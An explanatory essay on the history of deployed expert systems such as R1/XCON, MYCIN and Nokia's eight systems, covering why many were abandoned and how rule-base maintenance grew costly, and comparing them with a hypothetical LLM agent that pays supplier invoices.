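# What the rise and decline of deployed expert systems predicts about autonomous agents

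## What is an expert system, and what is an LLM agent?

An expert system is a computer program that applies hand-written rules, drawn from human specialists, to a narrow task, such as identifying the bacteria behind an infection or checking that a computer order includes every necessary part. Companies and hospitals began using expert systems in about 1980, and most of the early commercial ones had fallen out of use by the early 1990s. An LLM agent is a more recent kind of program built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The agent works through a task in several steps by calling software tools and reading the results.

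Expert systems and LLM agents are both programs that do a specialist's job in an organisation whose products, suppliers and policies keep changing. Whether LLM agents will have the same problems as expert systems depends partly on where each kind of system stores its knowledge and who can correct that knowledge.

### Rules, facts and an inference engine

*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) applies the term to programs that use substantial knowledge of a specific field, and takes "expert" to imply narrowness as well as competence. Expert systems keep this knowledge in a separate, explicit form, whereas ordinary programs embed theirs in procedures. Using a payroll program's knowledge of tax to give tax advice, for example, would require recoding the program.

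An expert system usually has three parts. The rule base holds the IF-THEN rules. Working memory holds the facts of the current case and whatever the program has worked out so far. The inference engine, or interpreter, is general code that compares the rules with the facts and applies the ones that match. Because the engine is separate from the rules, engineers could reuse it for a different subject. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes how a Stanford group took a program for infectious diseases, replaced its rules with rules about breathing tests, and had a working system for lung disease, which they called PUFF.

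Four early systems recur in this history. DENDRAL, which the Stanford group began in 1965, inferred the structure of organic molecules from laboratory instrument readings. MYCIN, whose engine PUFF borrowed, diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs. PROSPECTOR, from the research institute SRI, advised geologists looking for ore (Hart, Duda and Einaudi, 1978). R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, checked customers' orders for VAX-11/780 computers, added missing parts and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machines.

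### One cycle of R1

In the spring of 1980 R1 had 772 rules, a number that later ran into the thousands. One of them deals with a small problem of space. Many of a VAX's peripheral devices connected to a shared channel called the Unibus. Each device needed a module, meaning one or more circuit boards, and the boards plugged into slots in a backplane, which sat in a box inside a cabinet. A multiplexer, a module that lets several terminals share one connection, also needed room in the cabinet for a connection panel. McDermott, in *The Formative Years* (1981), gives an English translation of the rule for this case, PUT-UB-MODULE-6. In plainer words it has eight conditions and one action:

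IF
- the current subtask is to place Unibus modules in the backplanes of a box
- working memory names the module to try next
- the module is a multiplexer for terminals
- the module has no panel space yet
- working memory shows what type of slot it needs, and how many
- a backplane of the right type has enough free slots
- working memory shows the load on that backplane
- working memory shows where in the box the backplane sits

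THEN switch to the subtask of checking panel space for a multiplexer.

Suppose working memory contains facts that fit all eight conditions. In the first step of the cycle, called matching, the interpreter finds every rule whose conditions the facts in working memory satisfy. According to McDermott (1980), several rules in *R1* qualified on almost every cycle, often in more than one way.

The interpreter must then select one match. R1 relied heavily on a preference for special cases. If one match uses all the facts that another uses, plus others, the interpreter picks the fuller match, on the assumption that its rule fits the situation more closely. An ordinary rule for placing modules might also match here, but the multiplexer rule goes first because it also uses the facts about the type of module and its panel space.

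Finally, the interpreter carries out the THEN part, which in this case only writes a new subtask into working memory. Every R1 rule includes the name of its subtask, so on the next cycle the placement rules no longer match and the panel-space rules do. Once no panel-space work remains, a general rule closes that subtask and R1 goes back to placing modules.

In a trace of a sample order, R1 made this kind of switch when it entered the subtask of placing a Unibus module on cycle 667 and the subtask of finding panel space for a multiplexer on cycle 668. The order had 142 components and took 1,591 cycles. Across 20 sample orders, R1 averaged 1,056 cycles and about two and a half minutes of processor time per order.

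MYCIN's engine worked backward from a possible conclusion. It looked for rules that could establish the conclusion, then tried to determine whether each of their conditions held, using either data the physician typed in or further rules. MYCIN's rules also carried a degree of confidence. One rule that Feigenbaum prints applies when a blood culture from a patient with weakened defences contains a bacterium that is rod-shaped and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test). The rule counts this as evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that the bacterium is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

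### Knowledge engineers and the edge of the rule base

A knowledge engineer turns what specialists know into rules and keeps the rules up to date. Interviews alone were seldom enough, because much of an expert's skill consists of good guesses and habits that the expert has never put into words, so engineers also worked from cases. For PUFF, they used 100 patient records to develop 55 rules, which took under 50 hours with a lung specialist and less than 20 person-weeks of the engineers' time. On 150 other cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with expert readings about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the team required.

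McDermott had a similar experience at Digital. The experts could readily list the subtasks of configuring a computer and the normal action in each, but McDermott found that they were not "particularly good at producing the exceptional cases on demand". The exceptions came out only when an expert saw a mistake R1 had made. McDermott would then find the rule that caused it, ask what the expert would have done and how the expert would have known to do it, and often copy the rule with one more condition. A rule base built this way consists of ordinary rules with layers of exceptions on top, and it covers only the exceptions somebody has run into.

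This explains why expert systems had a reputation for brittleness, the tendency to give unreliable answers at or beyond the edge of the cases their builders designed them for. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the mild form, in which a question falls outside the rules and the system fails or answers that it does not know, so the user can see the problem. A worse form arises because, as Bobrow and colleagues noticed, explicit rules often leave out the limits of the knowledge they express. MYCIN had rules that connected symptoms with diseases but no model of how a disease produces symptoms, so it could not independently check whether a rule made sense for an unusual patient.

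The same thing could happen with the multiplexer rule. If Digital had released a multiplexer that needed no panel, PUT-UB-MODULE-6 would still have matched it, and R1 might have added a cabinet to the order to make room for a panel that did not exist.

### An agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a week and gives them to an LLM agent. For each invoice, the agent finds the matching purchase order, the company's record of what it ordered and at what price. The agent pays the invoice if the two agree, the goods have arrived, and the amount is within a limit, say $5,000. All other invoices go to a clerk.

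The model at the centre is a general-purpose one that the company rents from an AI developer. Around it sits the scaffold, which is everything that makes the model an agent:

- Instructions in ordinary English set out the job, the payment limit and the cases that belong with the clerk.
- Tools are pieces of conventional software that the model can call by generating a request in a fixed format. This agent has tools for searching purchase orders, looking up deliveries, sending payments and forwarding an invoice to the clerk.
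- Memory comes in a short and a long form. The short form is the text in front of the model during one task, which has a maximum length. For anything that has to last longer, the scaffold stores notes and documents and retrieves them when they seem relevant, for example a note that one supplier always bills freight separately.
- Checks are ordinary code that can block a request from the model.

An invoice for twelve office chairs, at $2,340, might go through as follows.

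1. The scaffold puts the instructions, the tool descriptions and the invoice into one text and sends it to the model.
2. The model generates a request to search for the purchase order number on the invoice.
3. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the text: twelve chairs at $195 each.
4. From this longer text the model generates a request for the delivery record, which shows that only ten chairs have arrived.
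5. The model generates a request to forward the invoice to the clerk, with a sentence about the two missing chairs. The scaffold carries out the request, and the task ends.

If all twelve chairs had arrived, the model would have called the payment tool instead. An agent's permissions are the actions it may take without a person's approval, and here they include payments up to the limit. The company has written the limit into the payment tool's code as well as the instructions, so the tool rejects a larger sum whatever the model generates. No code checks whether the invoice and the purchase order agree, so the company depends on the model for that check.

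As in R1's cycle, a store of facts determines the loop's next step, and each step changes the store. The two differ in how they select that step. R1's interpreter picked a named rule, which an engineer could look up, dispute and edit. The LLM computes its next request using billions of numerical weights, usually with some randomness, and there may be no written explanation of why short deliveries go to the clerk.

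### The two side by side

| | Expert system | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge sits | In explicit rules and a database of facts | In the model's weights, and in the instructions, notes and documents around it |
| Who changes it | Knowledge engineers, rule by rule | The AI developer changes the model; the company changes the scaffold |
| What happens on an unfamiliar case | No rule matches, or a rule matches that does not fit | The model generates a plausible next step, which may be wrong |
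| Whether it advises or acts | Mostly advises, and a person decides or checks | Acts within its permissions |

Bădică and colleagues describe the difference in knowledge by calling expert systems glass boxes and LLMs black boxes. But it was mainly specialists who could understand what was inside an expert system. R1's rules in their original notation looked so little like English that most people at Digital needed someone to translate them. An LLM agent leaves a readable log of its tool calls, so a clerk can see what it did with an invoice even if the reason for a particular choice is unclear.

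Expert systems and LLMs are also corrected differently. An engineer could add a fact to an expert system and it stayed there. If a user tells an LLM that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use the statement for the rest of the conversation, but its weights do not change and the next user gets the old answer. Changing the weights requires further training, which is slow and expensive. A company can get round much of this limit through the scaffold. Our invented company can add a line about a new supplier to the instructions, and the line will be part of every task from then on. Unlike a rule in R1, though, the line has no guaranteed effect, because the model only uses it as more text from which to predict what comes next.

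*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes the intended arrangement: engineers help experts build a system that other people then use to get advice. R1 did more than give advice, since it altered orders and its diagrams went to the factory floor. But McDermott relates that when R1 came into regular use in 1980, the employee who had previously configured the VAX-11/780s became its "supervisor" and examined its diagrams before technicians worked from them. The paying agent handles routine invoices without such a supervisor.

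### Drift and silent failure

Organisations deploy both kinds of system based on how they perform in tests, under the conditions at the time. Drift is a change after deployment in the surroundings, the inputs or the system itself that makes those test results less valid. For the invoice agent, the surroundings change when the company adopts a new policy on part deliveries. The inputs change when a supplier redesigns its invoices. The system changes when the AI developer replaces the model with a newer version, or when a manager edits the instructions.

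An expert system could go out of date even when nobody changed its rules. In 1980, R1's database described the 420 components that Digital supported for the VAX, and every new product made it incomplete until somebody wrote an entry.

A silent failure produces no error message and goes unnoticed in ordinary use. Drift often causes silent failures, but it can also cause loud ones. If the company moves its purchase orders to a new database and the search tool returns an error, someone will hear about it the same morning. A silent failure can also be present from the first day. About a third of R1's rules, excluding those that only produced output, never fired in McDermott's 20 sample orders. A mistake in one of those rules could have gone unnoticed for a long time, until an order triggered the rule.

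The invoice agent might fail silently if a supplier starts sending payment reminders that look like invoices and carry new numbers. The agent finds the purchase order and the delivery record, confirms that the amount is under the limit, and pays a second time. The payment tool reports success. The supplier has little reason to complain, and the week's total of processed invoices looks normal.

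## How many deployed expert systems lasted, and why were the others dropped?

The best count of how long commercial expert systems lasted comes from a telephone survey. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) followed up an important group of the systems listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. By 1992 about a third of them were thriving, while most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned.

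If the losses came at a steady rate, a fall to one third in five years means about a fifth of the remaining systems disappeared each year. At that rate, a company with ten such systems in 1987 would have had about five left in 1990. Companies drop conventional software too, so the figure would be easier to judge next to the rate for conventional software of the same age.

According to Gill, the most significant reasons so many of the systems were short-lived appeared to be managerial. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities shifted. Gill concluded that missed technical or economic targets did not explain the systems' short lives.

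With an expert system, the loss of developers and a bad handover could easily be the same event. If the knowledge engineer left and the rules were as hard to read as R1's, the program would still run, but nobody could safely change it. Its advice would get worse as products and policies changed, so users would have less reason to accept it.

Users could also lose interest in a system that gave good advice. Gill (1996), in *Expert Systems Usage*, found that long-term use was significantly related to how a system had changed its users' tasks, as predicted by job design research, which studies how the content of a job affects motivation. On this view, a system that took over the skilled part of users' jobs and left them the typing might lose them even if its advice was accurate.

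### What the catalogue leaves out

Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002) point out in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* that the systems in Gill's survey had initially been reported as successes. Projects that never got past a prototype had little chance of appearing in a catalogue, so the share of all expert-system projects that lasted was probably below a third. There may also be some bias in the other direction. Gill remarks that many well-publicised applications turned out to be pure hype, and a plain system that did a small job well might have lasted for years without anyone listing it.

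The selection affects the reported causes of abandonment as well as the count of surviving systems. A system generally had to work, or at least seem to, before anyone would present it as a commercial application. Gill's sample therefore mostly excluded the systems with the worst technical problems, which makes it less surprising that technical failure was rare among the rest.

An expert system's fame depended partly on luck. O'Keefe and Preece observe in *The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that R1, which Digital renamed XCON, is widely remembered because the VAX computers it configured sold well. Systems that configured computers later discontinued are largely forgotten.

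*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* is more encouraging. It found records of 440 expert systems in use in the publications of those years, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours, minutes or seconds. But people usually write about a system when it is new and working, and they seldom publish again when they switch it off, so the count is better evidence of how many systems companies launched than of how many they kept.

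It is also likely to be a small part of the total. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a newsletter issue, estimated that several hundred mid-sized to large systems and several thousand smaller ones were in use, for jobs such as help desks and equipment repair. The newsletter's staff based these estimates on vendors' answers and conversations, and trusted the overall picture more than any single number. If the estimates were even roughly right, most working expert systems left no published record, and nobody knows how long they lasted.

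### Eight systems at Nokia

The Nokia study covers far fewer systems than Gill's, but in much more detail. Nokia Research Center began developing eight expert systems between 1986 and 1990, and the study's three authors, who had worked on them, looked back at the systems more than ten years later.

| System | Job | What became of it by about 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing boiler plants and other large structures | In use; a separate company had sold it since 1989 as Design++ |
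| RFT | Designing radio circuits for mobile phones | Only the graphical interface survived, as part of another product |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Moved to a separate company in 1992; apparently still in use |
| DXLib | Finding information in equipment manuals | In use |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans for a Finnish bank | Apparently still in use |
| CabCon | Designing cables | Limited, mostly experimental use until 1996 |
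| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | In regular use until about 1997 |
| DMG | Diagnosing faults in radio links | In regular use until about 1992 |

Five of the eight applications had survived in some form, a higher share than in Gill's survey and over a longer period. But Nurminen and colleagues had chosen their group's most influential and widely used applications, and they were judging their own work. They warn that their group's culture may have biased the results.

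Some of the systems counted as having survived changed a good deal. RFT was meant to collect design rules from experienced engineers and pass them to less experienced ones elsewhere. The team built a prototype fairly easily, but keeping the rules up to date became a problem, and the automated design was too inflexible for engineers whose goals changed as they worked. The part that lasted was a convenient way to draw circuits on a screen. Nokia Planner could schedule a project automatically, but its users mostly moved the tasks around by hand.

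MATIAS was the only one of the eight that successfully used IF-THEN rules in regular operation. Its few thousand rules, divided into modules, covered Finland's complicated regulations for farm loans, including state subsidies. The bank wanted faster loan decisions, and MATIAS gave branch staff access to knowledge they lacked. Most of that knowledge was already in policy documents, so the knowledge engineers had less need to get an expert to explain unspoken habits. They still had trouble checking and maintaining such a large rule base.

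The engineering systems were harder to express as rules. A circuit or a boiler has parts with sizes, formulas and connections, and the developers found it easier to describe each part as a software object with its own properties. In a large, loosely organised rule base, an engineer who changed one number in one rule had to understand everything the change might affect, and might have to retest the whole application.

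### Should an expert system have a narrow job in a stable setting?

In a 1997 review of what worked in artificial intelligence, Hayes-Roth advised developers to look for a narrow problem, a single objective and a stable environment. The Nokia paper disagreed, most firmly about stability. It accepted that a stable environment made a system easier to build, but argued that expecting one was unrealistic when companies were releasing new products ever faster. All eight Nokia systems had to cope with changing environments.

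Their case against narrow scope follows from this. With a fixed budget, a team can build a system that solves a small part of a problem very well, or one that produces rough drafts across a large part for an expert to finish. If a new technology then changes the problem slightly, the narrow system may no longer apply at all, however well it handled the old cases. The broad system still covers most of the problem, and the expert can do the rest. This arrangement also suited Nokia's engineers, who generally preferred control to automation.

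The eight cases give this argument only mixed support. The two narrow systems were DMG, which had the shortest life of the eight, and MATIAS, which was among the longest-lived. Of the six broader systems, CabCon and DXCON were out of use by 1997. CabCon had too few rules to generate the variety of cables customers needed, and users found correcting its designs clumsy without a graphical interface. None of the eight had a stable environment, so the study shows that a system can last without one, but not whether the three that ended would have lasted longer with one.

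A narrow system could also last if it handed unfamiliar cases to a person. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) describes an expert system that the drug company Eli Lilly used to monitor its fermentation tanks. Once the specialist who did this work was satisfied that the system reached the same conclusions as he did, it took over that part of his job, saving him 40 hours a month. It paged him or an assistant whenever it detected a problem or its conclusion about a tank was uncertain.

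Nokia configured several hundred deliveries with DXCON, even though some operations could take half an hour, and stopped using it when its fixed telephone exchange business became less important. O'Keefe and Preece regard growth in the underlying task as one of the conditions for a successful expert system, but DXCON's task shrank. A survey that recorded only whether a system was still in use would count DXCON as a failure.

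### The vendors and their machines

Most accounts of the decline of expert systems are about the companies that sold them. Gaines reproduces a 1985 projection that the artificial intelligence market would grow from $719 million that year to $4.2 billion in 1990, when the largest item would be specialised computers, at nearly $1.6 billion. According to Gill, a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be about a tenth of that size.

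Many of the specialised computers were Lisp machines, workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language of most AI research. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, describes how they lost out to general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun, which had far more customers and much lower prices. The cost of the machines also held back some expert systems, such as RFT, which never reached many users partly because it ran only on an expensive engineering workstation.

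But the collapse of the Lisp machine can explain only some of the abandoned systems. Cutter Information Corp. estimated that Lisp workstations made up about 20 percent of the hardware for expert systems in 1989. Most of the rest were PCs, ordinary workstations, Digital's computers and IBM mainframes. Lisp machines were probably more common among the early systems in Gill's survey, but a company could move a system it valued to other hardware. Nokia's developers rewrote most of their systems in the common languages C and C++, usually for ordinary PCs. This took extra work, but by then they knew which parts people needed and could make those parts faster and more robust.

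The vendors' troubles also began before users lost confidence. Several companies that sold tools for building expert systems closed in 1987 and 1988, and several others did worse in 1989 than they expected. Over the same period, according to the newsletter, the companies that used expert systems became steadily more committed to them. Sales of mainframe tools in the United States rose from $11 million in 1988 to about $22 million in 1989, and sales of mid-sized tools rose from $23.5 million to about $30 million. Sales of both fell well short of the newsletter's forecasts, but it still predicted that 1991 and 1992 would be even better.

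The newsletter's editor, Paul Harmon, had changed his mind by 2018. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is the transcript of a meeting at which Harmon and a number of people who had founded or worked for these companies discussed what went wrong. Harmon now thought that there had never been enough demand, and that the idea of several expert systems in every company had been wrong from the start. The others rejected this, but they did not agree on an alternative:

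- Doug Lenat blamed the tools. Customers who bought ART, a tool from the company Inference, usually began by turning off its advanced features because they did not understand them.
- Brad Allen, who had worked at Inference, blamed misleading early sales. The company was earning a million dollars a month soon after its first delivery, but much of the money came from the government and from organisations that only wanted to try the technology.
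- Denny Brown of Teknowledge pointed to the lack of a common standard, which database companies had in the query language SQL.
- Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped to found two of the companies, thought they had offered customers the wrong thing: "We were selling reasoning, not answers."

Senator's explanation is close to Feigenbaum's. Vendors sold shells, which were inference engines without rules, but most of the cost of an expert system was in acquiring the knowledge. Customers wanted a product that already contained the knowledge for their problem.

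This helps explain why it was hard to make money selling expert-system shells, but it explains less about why a factory or an insurer stopped using a system it already had. Feigenbaum recalled that his company's customers were mostly research groups. When he tried to move a system from the research side of the oil company Shell into its everyday computing, the manager in charge of information systems refused. Such managers feared anything that might disrupt the systems they already ran. An expert system in that position would have no department permanently responsible for it once its developers moved on, which may partly explain the failed handovers in Gill's survey.

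### Rules inside ordinary software

While the vendors were closing or merging, their techniques spread into other products. Feigenbaum remembered that some employees of the database company Oracle attended a course he taught in the mid-1980s and told him they could simply put rules inside their own system. Senator confirms that rule processing became a feature of Oracle and other database systems.

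Some of the old companies changed how they described their products. O'Keefe and Preece report that the makers of Crystal, a popular European tool, first marketed it as a way to build expert systems and later as a rule-based programming language. The word "expert" never appeared in the documentation for Level 5 Object, a leading PC tool. Neuron Data, which had sold the expert-system shell NEXPERT, became Blaze Software and used the same modelling tools to handle companies' business rules.

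Business rules are written policies, such as the conditions for a discount or a loan, put into a form that a program can apply. At the Computer History Museum meeting, Harmon said that banks and government bodies had invested heavily in them, and that Wells Fargo, when he last heard, had about 300 people working on rules. The software came from former expert-system vendors. Harmon considered this knowledge much easier to capture than an expert's rules of thumb, because it was already in a rule book. The knowledge MATIAS needed was also already written down, but RFT's rules had to come from experienced engineers.

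Relabelling makes the decline look steeper than it was, because counts of products or papers with "expert system" in the title leave out programs that still apply rules under another name. O'Keefe and Preece add that when owners wanted to extend a successful small expert system, developers often rebuilt it with conventional software. The counts could therefore also leave out systems that had succeeded.

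Absorption does not account for the individual systems that companies abandoned. Oracle took over a technique, but not the rules that one insurer had collected about its own risks. Peter Hart, whose company Syntelligence sold expert systems to insurers and banks, told a historian at the meeting that after the company was sold, its experience did not return to universities, where others could have used it.

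### Poor management or a poor technology?

Senator gives technical reasons why expert systems were dropped. They were brittle, could not learn, coped badly with incomplete information and were expensive to build and maintain. They also often dealt with only a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so even a program that diagnosed perfectly would save little time.

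O'Keefe and Preece take the opposite view, that expert systems "rarely fail due to technical problems", because developers generally find a way around them. Yet their own explanation of how small systems come to be dropped includes unresolved technical problems, such as a bad interface or an inability to handle important variations of the task. These failures tend to come early. A system that survives this stage may be dropped later because its task has changed or no longer matters. Gill's survey mainly covered systems at the later stage, so its findings fit both views.

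There is good evidence that a system could work, pay for itself and still be difficult to keep. Brown described one that Teknowledge built for GMAC, the finance arm of General Motors, to spot fraud and mismanagement in car dealers' accounts. GMAC had only two people who could do this, and they could not keep up. Shortly before the test version was ready, a bankruptcy cost GMAC $8 million. When the developers ran the program on the earlier accounts, they found that it would have caught the problem about a year before the bankruptcy. Brown said the project had earned back twice its cost eight months before deployment. But building such systems took Stanford graduates with master's degrees in artificial intelligence, and a company might well have needed someone similar to change the rules later.

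Studies disagree on whether expert systems needed managers' backing to succeed. A study by Guimaraes, Yoon and Clevenson, cited in the Nokia paper, covered 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of them very small and built by one person. It found that success depended on factors such as the importance of the problem and the quality of the developers, but found no evidence that it depended on managers' backing. Duchessi and O'Keefe compared three successes with three failures and found that backing did matter. It may matter less for a small program that its author maintains. Millett and Powell, who studied one company's expert systems, list too few resources for maintenance among the main causes of failure.

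The technical and managerial explanations overlap on maintenance, because managers decide whether to pay for it but its cost depends on the technology. Nurminen and colleagues quote an estimate that maintenance makes up 70 percent of the lifetime cost of ordinary software, and they believe that rule bases cost even more to maintain. Expertise changes often, a small edit can affect distant parts of the rule base, and a second expert may see the subject differently from the one who supplied the rules. A company that budgeted for an expert system as if it were ordinary software could therefore run short of money for maintenance even if the system worked as promised.

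Feigenbaum had made a similar point in notes that the moderator read out in 2018. He wrote that a rule base starts to go out of date almost before it is in operation, and that people are unwilling to pay to keep it current. Peter Friedland, another of the founders, objected that organisations do pay when they would otherwise lose a rare expert. His example was a sergeant who scheduled cargo planes at an American air base. As soon as the sergeant retired, the Air Force hired him back as a consultant at much greater cost. Feigenbaum replied by citing how much Digital had spent each year to maintain XCON.

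## Why did Digital's configuration system need constant rewriting?

R1, which Digital called XCON, is the best-documented case of expert-system upkeep. Digital's engineers had to keep rewriting it, mainly because the company kept changing its products and giving the program more to do, and because the rules they added each time made the next change harder.

| Date | Rules | State of the program |
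|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | A prototype that handled simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for formal testing |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten in a new version of its language |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all Digital's assembly plants in the United States |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Configuring every VAX-11 made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

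The counts up to December 1980 come from McDermott, the figure of 2,500 from Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, and the last count from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). At the 1987 rate, Digital's maintainers were changing about 60 rules a week.

### More exceptions than basic rules

The prototype took about three person-months to build and could configure simple orders correctly. McDermott guessed from its mistakes on harder orders that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had three times as many rules, so the special cases had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

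R1 also needed eight to ten facts about each component. Digital had no single record of these facts, and collecting them for all 420 components took about three person-months.

By early 1980 the rule base was already repetitive. McDermott and three colleagues could have translated it into the new version of OPS, R1's rule language, in a few weeks, but they rewrote it instead, which took about four person-months. They dropped about 100 rules that only checked whether a subtask had ended and about 50 that fetched extra facts about components. They removed another 150 by merging duplicates, writing more general rules and simplifying the method.

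They also added about 50 rules. Half of these replaced ordinary program code that McDermott had used for two subtasks because the experts insisted, wrongly, that they had explained everything relevant. McDermott came to think that R1 would probably need more than one rewrite of this kind.

Most of the rules added to R1 in the second half of 1980 met new demands. Only about 100 of the 350 filled gaps that problem reports had exposed. Another 50 or so let R1 configure an incomplete order a second time without adding parts, after an assembly plant complained that the completed version was unusable there. About 100 more handled orders from customers who wanted many nearly identical computers set up in a particular way. The last 100 planned the layout of the cabinets on the customer's floor. R1 had previously placed everything in a straight line, as if the room were endlessly long, so it could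 not calculate the exact lengths of some cables.

The program also slowed down because orders became more complex, the second pass took extra time, and R1 moved to a computer on which it ran three times more slowly. The average processor time per order rose from 2.5 minutes to about 15. Digital wanted less than two minutes, so Charles Forgy, the main designer of OPS, was already rewriting the interpreter in another programming language.

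Digital also wanted R1 to configure more kinds of computer. In October 1980 two employees extended it to the VAX-11/750, and the company then turned to its older PDP-11 line, which had more than ten times as many components as the VAX. McDermott had nearly started with the PDP-11 in 1978, and he later believed that if he had, Digital would probably never have adopted R1.

### The 1979 test and the first year of use

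In October and November 1979, Digital gave R1 its 50 most recent orders and had six experts check the results. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. After each batch of ten, McDermott corrected the rules, an engineer corrected the component data, and R1 processed the failed orders again along with the next batch.

R1 made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten involved details too fine for Digital's human configurers to have worked out. The experts were very impressed, and people at Digital expected R1 to get at least 90 percent of orders right before long.

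From May to December 1980, however, the plants sent in problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. An engineer investigated the reports and sorted the problems into five classes of roughly equal size:

- a wrong description of a component in the database
- wrong knowledge in the rules
- missing knowledge in the rules
- an error in the order data that somebody had entered
- confusion on the part of the person reporting, when nothing was wrong.

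These reports disturbed many people at Digital, but R1 may have been doing no worse than in the test. If the five classes were equally common, each accounted for about 8 percent of orders, and faults in R1's own data and rules accounted for about 24 percent. The 12 mistakes in the test's 50 orders also come to 24 percent, if no order had more than one. The match is partly luck, since checkers at the plants may have missed some mistakes and the orders had become more complex. But it suggests that correcting the 12 mistakes had done little for later orders.

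McDermott thought R1 needed constant rewriting because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. A fix for a rare combination of parts helps only when the same combination comes up again, and the next difficult order will probably contain a different one. Compton, Preston and colleagues make the same point about expert systems in general in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*. A system that tests well before deployment will probably make few errors, but nobody knows what they will be, when they will happen or how much they will matter.

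By the same arithmetic, about 16 percent of orders had reports caused by input errors and user confusion, which better rules could not have prevented.

### The people who looked after R1

At first, upkeep was a part-time job for a few people. The supervisor who checked R1's diagrams passed database problems to an engineer at Digital. Rule problems went to McDermott, who fixed them on monthly visits.

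By December 1980 Digital had a group of 12 people working on R1, but only five of them worked on its rules. One managed the group, three collected component data, and three worked on how R1 fitted in with the departments that used it. These last three also designed the problem report form and dealt with input errors and mistaken reports.

Getting R1 ready for use had taken less than one person-year, so a full year of the group's work would be more than twelve times the original effort. Some of that work extended R1 to other computers, which is not maintenance in the narrow sense, but the figures still fit the view of Polit, who worked at Digital, that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system.

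Polit describes the handover from Carnegie Mellon as successful but difficult. Most of the group taking over were Digital engineers with no AI expertise, and none of them had used R1's language. According to McDermott, each person who worked on the rules needed about three months to learn the language well. But the group needed about a year, and a lot of help from the university, before it could take over the program, which by then had about 1,000 rules. A company without that help might have lost the program at this point, as Gill's survey suggests some did.

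Digital had the same problem when Carnegie Mellon delivered XSEL, an expert system that helped salespeople choose components. XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system, so the company had to train other people. It then set up a permanent training programme, with 14 weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

### Three rules for a cable

An engineer could add a rule to R1 without touching the others, and this was supposed to make rule bases easy to extend. But the effect of a rule depends on which other rules match the same facts. Take an invented program that chooses cables for disk drives:

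1. IF a drive has no cable, THEN add a long cable.
2. IF a drive has no cable and is in the processor's cabinet, THEN add a short cable.
3. IF a drive has no cable and is an X9, THEN add a shielded cable.

Like R1, the program applies the most specific rule when more than one matches. An ordinary drive in the processor's cabinet matches rules 1 and 2, and it gets a short cable because rule 2 is more specific. When the company released the X9, an engineer added rule 3 and tested it successfully on an X9 in a separate cabinet.

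Then a customer orders an X9 in the processor's cabinet, and all three rules match. Rules 2 and 3 both take priority over rule 1, but each uses a fact the other doesn't, so the interpreter can't choose between them by preferring the special case. It has to use some other tie-breaker, and the X9 may get a short cable with no shielding.

The engineer can add "and is not an X9" to rule 2 or write a fourth rule for an X9 in the processor's cabinet. Either way, whoever adds the next exception should compare it with all the earlier ones. That adds up to 45 comparisons for ten exceptions and 4,950 for 100.

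Rules can also interfere with each other when they are in different parts of the program. Suppose a colleague wants customers who upgrade their computers to reuse their old cables. The colleague adds a rule, at an earlier stage of the program, that marks every drive on an upgrade order as already having a cable. If one of these customers orders a new X9, none of the cable rules will match, and the drive will arrive without a shielded cable, even though nobody has changed the cable rules.

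Redundancy comes from taking the quickest way to make a change. If the company releases an X10 and an X11 that also need shielding, an engineer can copy rule 3 twice and change the names. When a better shielded cable comes out, somebody has to find and edit all three rules. A single rule about drives that need shielding would have been easier to maintain, but whoever wrote rule 3 had only seen the X9. This is why McDermott thought rule bases had to grow piece by piece and would become convoluted as they grew.

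Many rules of this type also mixed facts about products with instructions about what to do next. *OPS-5 Rules*, from the University of Texas at Austin, gives a made-up rule in the style of R1 that adds a power supply to a cabinet and subtracts the space it takes up. The same rule replaces the current subtask with the next one, dealing with the power cord. An engineer who wanted to change only the order of the work would have to edit a rule about power supplies.

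In 1981 McDermott thought R1 was coping well with growth, because adding the second pass and the special customer settings had required almost no changes to existing rules. But the rules for customer settings mostly worked outside the main configuration rules, and people who had built R1 did much of the work on both additions. Six years later, when the system, by then called XCON, had seven times as many rules, Soloway and colleagues reported that it still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change.

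### A new language and the same products

Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and starting to write XCON's successor in it. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the maintenance of XCON a "nightmare". They say a major difficulty with large rule bases is that the rules usually don't make their individual purposes clear. The order in which rules apply is often unclear too, because it depends on the interpreter's general preferences. If the cable program had explicitly stated that a drive's model takes priority over its position, the X9 would have got the right cable.

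Digital's product knowledge had also become too complex for one person to maintain. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes how the R1 project divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise.

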